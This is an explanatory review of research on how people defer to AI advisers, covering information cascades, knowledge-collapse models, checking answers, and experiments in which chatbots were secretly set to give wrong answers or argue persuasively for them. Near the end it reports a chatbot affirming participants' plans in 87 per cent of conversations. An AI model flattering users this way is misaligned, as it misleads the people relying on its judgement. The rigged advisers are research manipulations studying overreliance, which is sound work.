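Without the adviser, the first resident says what they privately think. The second does too, because if their view differs from the first resident's, the evidence is evenly balanced, and under the tie-breaking rule in *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) people then follow their own view. If the first two residents agree, the third gives the same answer regardless of their private view, because two answers outweigh one private view. The fourth resident therefore learns nothing new from the third's answer and is in the same position as the third was.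 This is an information cascade, which *Steering the Herd* (2025) defines as the point at which society stops learning from people's private information. In the standard model, a cascade never ends (*Observational Learning with a Budget*, 2025).

If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third resident is in the same position as the first. The first two are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time, so the queue settles on the right answer in 49 of every 58 cases, or 84 per cent. When the same 101 people with the same private views wrote their answers down first, they were right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

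*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI adviser to this model. In its example, each user of a social media platform sees a news story, an AI label that rates it true or false, and the judgements of earlier users. If the AI is at least as accurate as a single user, the first user follows the label whatever they privately think. The second user learns nothing from the first user's judgement and also follows the label, as does everyone after them. A thousand matching judgements then provide no more evidence than the label alone, though an observer could easily mistake them for independent opinions.

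In the stairwell example, residents follow an adviser with 95 per cent accuracy from the start, which raises the group's accuracy from 84 to 95 per cent. They would also follow an adviser with 80 per cent accuracy, because it is still more accurate than any single resident, but the group would then be less accurate than with no adviser at all. Lu and colleagues describe a trade-off that greater accuracy doesn't remove. The cascade stops users' mistaken impressions from overturning a correct label, but it also shuts out the impressions that could have corrected a wrong one. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but those it does make are harder to overturn.

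Real users defer less than the users in the model. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average user gave the AI's prediction less weight than their own impression, but as much as the judgements of three to six other users. Most people gave it too little weight to follow it on its own, while a minority relied on it enough to start a cascade immediately. By the individual calculation, the majority relied too little on the AI. But their judgements still reflected some of what they had noticed themselves, which later users could use.

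In the simulations, too much trust in a weak AI did more harm than too little trust in a strong one. Showing different users different AI signals kept the crowd better informed across a wide range of conditions. A public that consults one dominant model doesn't get this benefit, because every user starts from the same signal. Sending slow-forming cascades to an expert for review helped mainly when users were still partly following their own impressions.

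### When people stop finding things out

A cascade hides information that people already have, and deference can also stop them from gathering more. The 2022 essay *Dangers of deference* observes that someone who is going to defer anyway has little reason to look for new facts, and that a group of such people will share the same mistakes and leave worthwhile possibilities unexplored. One reader replied that delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people right more often, as long as they delegate to mainstream thinkers. Both can be true, because delegating can help the person who does it even when it harms the group.

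Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of that loss in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, with two kinds of knowledge, general and specific. In an example from the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs general knowledge about shares, bonds and the economy, and specific knowledge about their own savings, plans and appetite for risk. People usually learn both at once. As *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) explains, when a doctor works through a difficult case, the effort helps the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. People aren't rewarded for that second benefit, so they make too little effort even without AI.

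In this model, an accurate AI adviser supplies specific answers but adds nothing to general knowledge. People then make less effort, and general knowledge shrinks. The adviser also draws on general knowledge, so its advice eventually gets worse. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI's accuracy is above a certain threshold, general knowledge disappears. Greater accuracy makes the modelled society better off up to a point, but can make it worse off after that.

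The Stone Center, the MIT research centre that circulated the paper, draws a drastic policy from this: a temporary moratorium on AI agents until general knowledge has recovered, then a permanent cap on how accurate they may be. That would mean knowingly giving some patients worse diagnoses than a machine could provide, based on a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a gentler remedy, better ways of sharing and pooling what people discover, always improves welfare in their model and makes a collapse less likely.

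How far the model applies depends on how much effort people would give up. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that the model predicts collapse only if people cut their effort sharply, and that summaries often omit this condition. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model uses identical cohorts with no overlap between generations. Real societies have older people who learnt things before the adviser arrived and can pass them on, and Robbins argues that including them would change the main results about stability. Older people would slow a collapse, but preventing one would depend on young people still asking them what they know.

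Anthropologists know a related problem as Rogers' paradox. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, so copiers do well while they are few. As they multiply, more of them copy from other copiers, their information goes out of date, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites earlier work by Collins and colleagues, who found that the paradox also holds when people copy from an AI system. It no longer holds if people notice that a copied answer has failed and go back to learning for themselves. A society can therefore tolerate a lot of deference if people stop deferring when an answer doesn't work.

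The number of advisers also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, compared AI systems that pool the beliefs of one locality or subject with a single system that pools everyone's. Local systems improved learning in every modelled environment, but replacing them with one global system made people worse informed about at least one thing.

### Checking an answer without producing it

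A dissenter who can demonstrate an error doesn't need a majority, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. A chatbot might take seconds to find the clause in an eighty-page lease that makes the landlord pay for structural repairs, and the tenant only has to read that clause to check. In such cases a person can supervise a far more capable adviser. Software now does this kind of checking for some mathematical proofs.

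Other answers are as hard to check as to produce. If the chatbot says that the lease contains no such clause, the tenant has to read all eighty pages to check. Checking a summary means reading the original, and confirming that a crack is cosmetic takes a surveyor. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until that year.

Some claims about computer programs are easier to check than others. Anyone can run a program on one input and see whether it finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine for all programs whether they finish on every possible input. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar proof to show that no system can be accurate, trusted, and able to reason at human level. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, although it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume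 that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof constructs a program, G, that takes two inputs: another program and a record of the AI system examining that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that the other program always finishes, G runs that program on the same two inputs and outputs something different from the result. Otherwise G stops immediately. People who assume that the system is accurate can prove that G always finishes, because G only runs programs that the system has correctly approved. But the system can never confirm this. If it approved G, someone could give G its own code and the record of that approval, and G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

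The theorem has little bearing on everyday advice. G was constructed only to defeat the system, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system could fail on such cases and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also don't claim that humans reason better overall, since the human proof depends on the assumption that the system is accurate, and no current chatbot is close to never being wrong. The theorem does rule out one argument for blanket trust, that if something were provable, an infallible machine would have said so.

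People who can't check an adviser's answer can still check its record. Some supporters of AI systems for strategy and policy want the public to trust these systems at least as much as the best human experts, if the systems earn that trust through consistent results that others can verify. They suggest testing the systems on forecasts, because events show whether a forecast was right even if nobody dared to dispute it. Sceptics point out that the biggest strategic questions are hard to test, so people may never have enough reason to rely on the answers. The supporters accept this but say that it applies equally to human pundits, and that most pundits would refuse to take the test.

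This is a good standard for trust, and a public that applied it would be far less credulous than people commonly fear. But someone has to track how accurate the AI has been on each subject. The residents would need records of its past answers about cracked walls and a surveyor's report on how those walls turned out.

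## Experiments in which the AI adviser is wrong

When someone accepts a correct answer from an AI adviser, researchers can't tell whether the person checked it first. To find out whether people check, they give one group an adviser rigged to make mistakes, let another group work alone, and compare the results. People who check the advice should reject most of the errors and do about as well as those working alone, while people who don't check should do worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments of this kind on nutrition choices, medical searches, mazes and law-school admission questions.

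The follow rate in these experiments is easy to confuse with the drop in accuracy. The follow rate is the share of people shown wrong advice who adopted it, including those who would have made the same mistake unaided. The drop in accuracy compared with people working alone excludes those mistakes, so it measures the harm better and is usually much smaller.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

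Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three studies with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. They preregistered their predictions and planned analysis for all three. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

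Participants could choose to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. In Study 1, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Study 3 repeated the test with 450 people, about half of whom received immediate feedback and money for correct answers.

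| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot gives correct advice | Chatbot gives wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include people who had the chatbot but didn't open it. In Study 1, people who had the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

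The 79.8 per cent figure may overstate the chatbot's influence, because Shaw and Nave had it give the same wrong answers that people tend to reach by themselves. People without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the bad advice had probably thought of the same answer already. People also chose when to ask, and may have asked more often when they were stuck. The 14-point drop in accuracy avoids both problems, because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had a chatbot and which puzzles it got wrong.

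Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time. They overrode it and solved the puzzle 19.7 per cent of the time, and overrode it but still got it wrong 7.1 per cent of the time. The researchers count every case of following the wrong answer as surrender, but they had only people's answers to go by. Someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the trap and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as having surrendered.

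The chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident than the others.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following bad advice. In Study 1, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following it. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have trusted AI more because the chatbot had seemed helpful.

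Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had the opposite effect. Shaw and Nave measured it with a two-minute test, and in Study 1 a score one standard deviation higher cut the odds of following bad advice by about three-quarters. The effect did not appear in Study 2, but it did in the combined data from all three studies. In the combined data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also more resistant to bad advice. The most likely explanation is that people who can solve a puzzle themselves can tell when the chatbot's answer is wrong. If so, intelligence would protect people less as questions got harder, which is when they most need an adviser.

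### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People followed bad advice about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent of the time) as without it (74.6 per cent). But those who rejected it under the limit had less time to find the right answer themselves. In the combined data, people under time pressure overrode a wrong chatbot and solved the puzzle only 6.2 per cent of the time.

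Participants in the paid half of Study 3 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learnt after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent for the unpaid group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so general suspicion of the chatbot doesn't explain the difference. Shaw and Nave always offered the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear whether the money, the feedback or both helped.

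Bad advice still did harm when people received pay and feedback. The paid group solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, a drop of 19 points, compared with only 12 points for the unpaid group. Pay and feedback improved people's own reasoning even more than their resistance to the chatbot.

But access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not lower people's overall accuracy. In Study 2, people with no time limit solved 51.9 per cent of puzzles with the chatbot and 46.9 per cent without the chatbot. Study 1's figures imply that access would help on average if the chatbot were right more than about 36 per cent of the time and people followed it as readily as they did in the experiment. Access does harm on the questions that the chatbot gets wrong, which are the ones where a group most needs somebody to disagree.

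### Film details that few people remember

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people with an AI adviser still admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

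In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

Among participants with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent in the three later experiments, and AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

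In Study 3, which had 843 participants, people with no AI and no money at stake got 28 per cent of the questions right, declined to answer 32 per cent and got 40 per cent wrong. With AI, they got 11 per cent right, declined 2 per cent and got 87 per cent wrong. AI more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Many of the extra errors came on questions where people would otherwise have admitted they did not know, and some on questions they would have got right by themselves.

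Other participants in Study 3 earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People with AI then asked for advice less often. They answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly and declined 8 per cent, while people without AI declined 41 per cent. On these averages, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same.

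Capraro told IBM Think that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own. The participants had little to go on except how the answer sounded, so the results also fit the idea of Epistemia, which Quattrociocchi and Capraro had helped to develop.

Following good advice is usually sensible, so when a reliable adviser raises people's accuracy, researchers can't tell whether those people have stopped thinking or have delegated well. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose questions the model gets wrong. When the adviser is nearly always wrong and people's accuracy falls below what they manage alone, the advice has clearly done harm.

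But the design can't show that people were foolish to take the advice. They didn't know that the researchers had selected the questions to defeat the model, and a chatbot is a reasonable source for a question about a turtle in a film. The researchers also put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one, about the car that a character drives, but they often got the others right. Participants who expected a good answer could therefore have been right about chatbots in general, even though this one was wrong.

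The design also can't show how often chatbots make such mistakes in ordinary use, or whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right. The researchers leave the second question open, and they don't claim to know why people stopped saying it. Some may have trusted the model, while others may have copied its answer because it was on the screen and easy to use. The rise in confidence suggests that many believed the answer.

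### When the adviser has a record

Most participants in these experiments never learnt that the adviser was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust once an adviser has a track record. University students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

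In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. When students learnt the correct answer after each conversation, 95 per cent of those whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, and so did 61 per cent of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, so the adviser's record made no difference. About 40 per cent of students would have switched by chance, because they had little confidence in their original answer.

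In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The adviser argued for a wrong answer, and overall 29 per cent of students gave up the correct one.

Some of these students only saw a message that gave the adviser's answer without reasons, so the 17 per cent of them who switched were deferring. Among students who had a conversation with the adviser, 42 per cent switched. Much of the adviser's influence therefore probably came from persuasion, although a fluent conversation may also have made the adviser seem more credible.

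Among students who had conversations with the adviser and received feedback, 21 per cent gave up a correct answer after the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, but 67 per cent did so after it had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 48 and 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record but made them more likely to accept a mistake from one with a good record. This supports the worry that an honest adviser's good record would lead people to accept its occasional mistakes. But the record here was only four answers long, and the adviser had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could.

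Students were also poor at telling mistakes from deception. In the first experiment, some students had an adviser that was always wrong in the first four conversations because somebody had told it to mislead them. On a scale of 1 to 7, these students rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 on average, and the likelihood that it had been told to mislead them at 5.9.

### People who ignore good advice

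Before chatbots, researchers worried about underreliance on algorithms at least as much as overreliance. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", which *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises as people discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

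The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Jones and colleagues found roughly this pattern with a chatbot. Reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. In their fourth experiment, students adopted an AI adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent.

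Recent experiments have also found that some people listen to AI but keep much of their own view. In the spring of 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). Their bonus depended on how the chosen portfolio performed. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio that GPT models had recommended, and could revise their choice.

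The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was only 37 per cent of the gap between the two recommendations. Nineteen per cent of participants changed nothing. Of those who revised their portfolios, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway on average. According to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically move about a third of the way towards a human adviser's recommendation, so these savers treated AI much like another person. There was no single correct portfolio, so it would be unfair to say they relied on the advice too little.

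People don't always act on the advice of an adviser they rate highly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after a discussion with a chatbot or another person, or without any advice. They found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ across the three groups. In the terms of the four-step argument, participants found the chatbot credible but did not defer to it. People may have clearer views about giving money away than about probability puzzles.

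*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found another kind of underreliance. Participants made personal finance decisions with an AI system whose advice was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance still accepted less of it as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own view. The decline was smaller when the system gave no advice on some decisions and had told people that it would do this, but that version tended to lower acceptance among people who thought they knew little about finance.

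Many participants in Shaw and Nave's studies also ignored good advice. In Study 2, 35 per cent opened the chatbot once or never. In the unpaid half of Study 3, people who rarely used the chatbot solved 47.6 per cent of the puzzles it got right, compared with 77.2 per cent for regular users. On the puzzles it got wrong, the rare users did better, solving 41.9 per cent compared with 26.8 per cent. Participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but avoiding it appears to have lowered people's scores on the first set of puzzles more than it raised them on the second.

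### Which remedies work

Some changes to these experiments made a large difference:

| Change | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | People reject wrong advice after consulting it | 20% | 42% |
| Feedback after repeated bad advice (Jones and colleagues) | People give up a confident, correct answer | 48% | 21% |
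| A bare recommendation in place of a conversation (Jones and colleagues) | People give up a confident, correct answer | 42% | 17% |
| Pay and penalties, advice on request (Marcoccia and colleagues) | People answer correctly | 11% | 16% |
| Pay and penalties, advice always on screen (Marcoccia and colleagues) | People answer correctly | 7% | 14% |

Feedback is the hardest of these to provide outside a laboratory, because people often consult a chatbot when nobody will later tell them the right answer. For example, someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice won't find out what would have happened if they had stayed.

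A more practical remedy is to make people answer before they see the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a form of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the stricter designs produced better decisions but were less pleasant to use. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to leave them out.

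Answering before hearing from the adviser isn't enough to keep people from deferring to it. All the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had recorded an answer first, and most of those who were unsure still switched. The Korean savers had also chosen first, and they kept much of their original choice. These experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of committing to an answer. Even if answering first didn't help the individual, it would preserve the independent answers that a group needs.

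Another option is for the adviser to admit doubt. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a chatbot's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. The effect depends on the wording, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which gives "I'm not sure, but..." as an example. Such phrases help only if the system is wrong more often when it uses them. If it expressed doubt at random, people would also reject more of its correct answers.

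Explanations often fail to stop people from relying too much on AI. Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely on a chatbot more, while links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In the Korean experiment, a short rationale had no detectable effect. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* reports that people relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but too much for demanding ones, and that explanations didn't significantly help with either. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which explanations reduced blind acceptance, but only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile.

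### Not objecting and being unable to object

These experiments are evidence for part of step 3, that people stop checking an AI system's answers. Many people accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved, became more confident, and passed up the option of saying they didn't know.

Most of them had little reason to object, however. They had no special knowledge of the films and stood to lose only a few cents. The format may also have encouraged them to accept the advice. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) points out that typical experiments consist of long series of decisions, which could make people complacent in a way that a single important decision would not.

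An earlier experiment came closer to giving people good grounds for challenging the AI. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report that participants with money at stake followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often led to poor outcomes for them and sometimes harmed third parties. In the experiment with students, some also gave up answers they had been 95 per cent sure of, though most kept theirs.

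Participants could overrule the adviser by typing a different answer, and more of them did so when they had a reason to care, so these results don't show that people had lost the ability to object. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of small payments that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their capacity to do so. That fits their data, although an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show what years of reliance might do.

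The experiments also don't test the fourth step, because participants answered privately and never had to contradict the adviser in front of anyone else. On the third step, the results support a narrower claim than the popular worry. They suggest that when little is at stake and nobody reveals the right answer, many people accept a chatbot's advice without checking it well enough to catch its mistakes.

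## Experiments on what makes an AI adviser convincing

People who consider a chatbot intelligent are more likely to take its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each of their 40 answers, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. They also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. The ratings fell into two groups: intelligence, such as knowing and deciding, and experience, such as fear and happiness.

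Higher ratings for intelligence went with a strong increase in advice-taking, and higher ratings for experience went with a slight decrease. Participants who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were no more willing to take its advice (a correlation of −0.10), although they reported trusting it more in general. Across the whole sample, people who reported more general trust in ChatGPT took its advice more often (a correlation of 0.41).

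ChatGPT's reputation was enough to make people change their answers, even though the advice attributed to it was no more accurate than they were. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time. When it conflicted with people's own answers, it was right only about half the time, but they switched to it 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy stayed at 63 per cent.

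The study doesn't prove that people defer to ChatGPT because it seems intelligent, since nobody varied how intelligent it seemed. People who know little geography might both admire the chatbot and switch answers more often. About half the participants rated ChatGPT after the quiz, so taking its advice may have improved their opinion of it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) offers some support for this last possibility. Across two experiments, one of which assigned the advice at random, people who had received AI advice were more confident in the AI afterwards.

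Perhaps few of these people thought they were dealing with a superior mind. The average intelligence rating in Colombatto and colleagues' study was 59 out of 100. The 529 people surveyed in Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults.

### Human likeness and visible reasoning

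Companies can change how an adviser seems to people without changing how good it is. Attempts to make advisers seem more human have had mixed results. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that this presentation changed what the study's 470 participants thought the systems could do. Stone found no effect from news stories that described ChatGPT in either human or computational terms. Even when people see an adviser as more human, they may not rely on it more. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants consulted panels of three AI advisers, and giving the advisers a human-like appearance made no significant difference to how much participants relied on them.

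Showing the adviser's reasoning might matter more. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and chatbots often display these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the display encourages deference in two stages. First, the steps resemble human thinking, so users come to see the system as something that can judge and decide. Second, users defer when they also believe that the system thinks better than they do. The first stage isn't enough by itself, since people can think too, and users wouldn't rely on most people to calculate a drug dose.

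Lack and colleagues then describe how people infer a system's general credibility from its test results, which they call the "fallacy of composition". Someone who sees a system detect pneumonia on chest scans may assume that it is good at diagnosis in general, although it may fail on rarer diseases or other groups of patients. Seeing a machine's reasoning may encourage people to assume that if it has one skill, it also has related ones, as a doctor would.

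The paper is conceptual and has no experiment, so it gives no figure for how much visible reasoning adds to perceived superiority or deference. In one suggestive study it cites, some clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". The paper also notes that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, but many of the others may not care enough about the answer to check it.

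*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested richer displays of AI advice, though not chains of thought. The AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode it in about 28 per cent of the cases where it was right and 39 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. The richer displays made them agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Their decisions still improved because the AI was usually right.

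Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. This would remove a source of false authority, but it would also make some errors harder to catch, because the reasons sometimes contain a false premise or omit a fact. Experts are more likely to notice these flaws. In dermatology experiments that the paper cites, explanations from AI made lay people more likely to follow its advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting advice that was wrong. Hiding the reasons from everyone would protect lay people but take away the doctors' advantage.

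### Is there a level at which people give in?

The popular worry is justified only if deference rises sharply beyond some level of perceived intelligence; a link between the two is not enough. This threshold is untested, as there appears to be no published experiment that gives people the same advice, attributes it to systems across a range of ability, and measures how often they follow it.

The closest studies compare kinds of source or vary what people know about a single system. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compares three styles of advice with and without source labels, but the contrast between expert and peer styles doesn't test different levels of machine ability. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people preferred AI advice in 27 per cent of ethical dilemmas at first and in 47 per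 cent after seeing how good GPT-4's advice was. Evidence of quality therefore increased their preference for AI advice, but two measurements can't show whether preference rises steadily or jumps.

In theory, the share of people who switch to an adviser's answer should rise fairly steadily as the adviser becomes more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, someone who wants to be right should switch when they think the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own chance of being right. If they are 60 per cent sure of their answer, they should switch for an adviser they believe is 70 per cent accurate. If they are 95 per cent sure, they should switch only if they think the adviser is more than 95 per cent accurate. This threshold varies by person and question, so people should start switching at different points as the adviser improves. The students in Jones and colleagues' study fit this pattern,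 since most of those who were unsure gave up their answers and most of those who were confident kept them.

A jump at one particular IQ would need another cause, such as a shared belief that a famous score settles arguments. An inexpensive experiment could test for such a jump. Researchers could show everyone the same wrong answer and tell different groups that it came from a system with an IQ-equivalent of 100, 120, 140, 160 or 180. About 80 people per label would usually be enough to detect a jump from 60 to 80 per cent between two labels in the share who followed the answer. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take nearly 1,500 per label. The same experiment could show whether influence eventually falls as the stated IQ rises, as it appeared to among the managers rated by their colleagues.

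### Moral questions and shared values

Many people who accept a chatbot's facts are less willing to accept its moral judgement. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at an average of 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. They were also fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Both questions were about AI in general, and people may answer differently when a particular system has just given them good advice.

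*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often doubted the robot's moral authority, even when they agreed with its suggestion. One wrote that the robot was probably useful for intelligence but that they didn't particularly trust it for advice. Nobody reported following it blindly, but people seldom describe their own behaviour that way, so this is weaker evidence than a count of decisions would be.

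Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked whether people want an adviser that shares their conclusions or their values. They used a standard questionnaire to measure the values of 121 participants in the United States and Britain. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation, and three chatbots responded to each dilemma.

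For a participant who valued kindness above achievement, the first chatbot would recommend going to the party out of kindness to the friend. The second would also recommend going, but for the sake of the participant's reputation. The third would recommend staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not exhausting oneself. When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they picked the third kind, which matched their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40 per cent of the time. They picked the first kind, which matched both, 31 per cent of the time, and the second, which matched only their decision, 29 per cent of the time.

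Random choice would have given each chatbot 33 per cent, so the preference is modest. It also depends on how the researchers defined agreement, because they inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what the person would do. Some participants may have been drawn to the third chatbot because its advice was less predictable. But they were willing to hear a case against the decision their values favoured, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that people only want agreement.

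Participants were more willing to ask a chatbot for advice than to let it act for them. They considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, and this time they could refuse all three. They refused in 12 per cent of cases when the chatbot would only advise, in 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and in 38 per cent when it would act for them. The advising and acting cases involved the same tasks, but the drafting cases involved different ones. People with stronger value preferences refused advice and drafts more often. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused drafts in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest.

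These choices were hypothetical, and choosing an adviser doesn't mean obeying it. Still, if people treated AI as a general authority, they would have little reason to care which values it used or to refuse its offers to act. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a related effect, that people rely less on an AI in writing tasks after seeing a description of its values. This may be because learning that an adviser has a point of view reminds people of their own.

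An adviser can also earn high ratings by agreeing with people. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot scored nearly one standard deviation higher than human advisers on rationality and trustworthiness, but it also affirmed participants' plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the humans. Participants who felt that an adviser agreed with them tended to see it as less manipulative.

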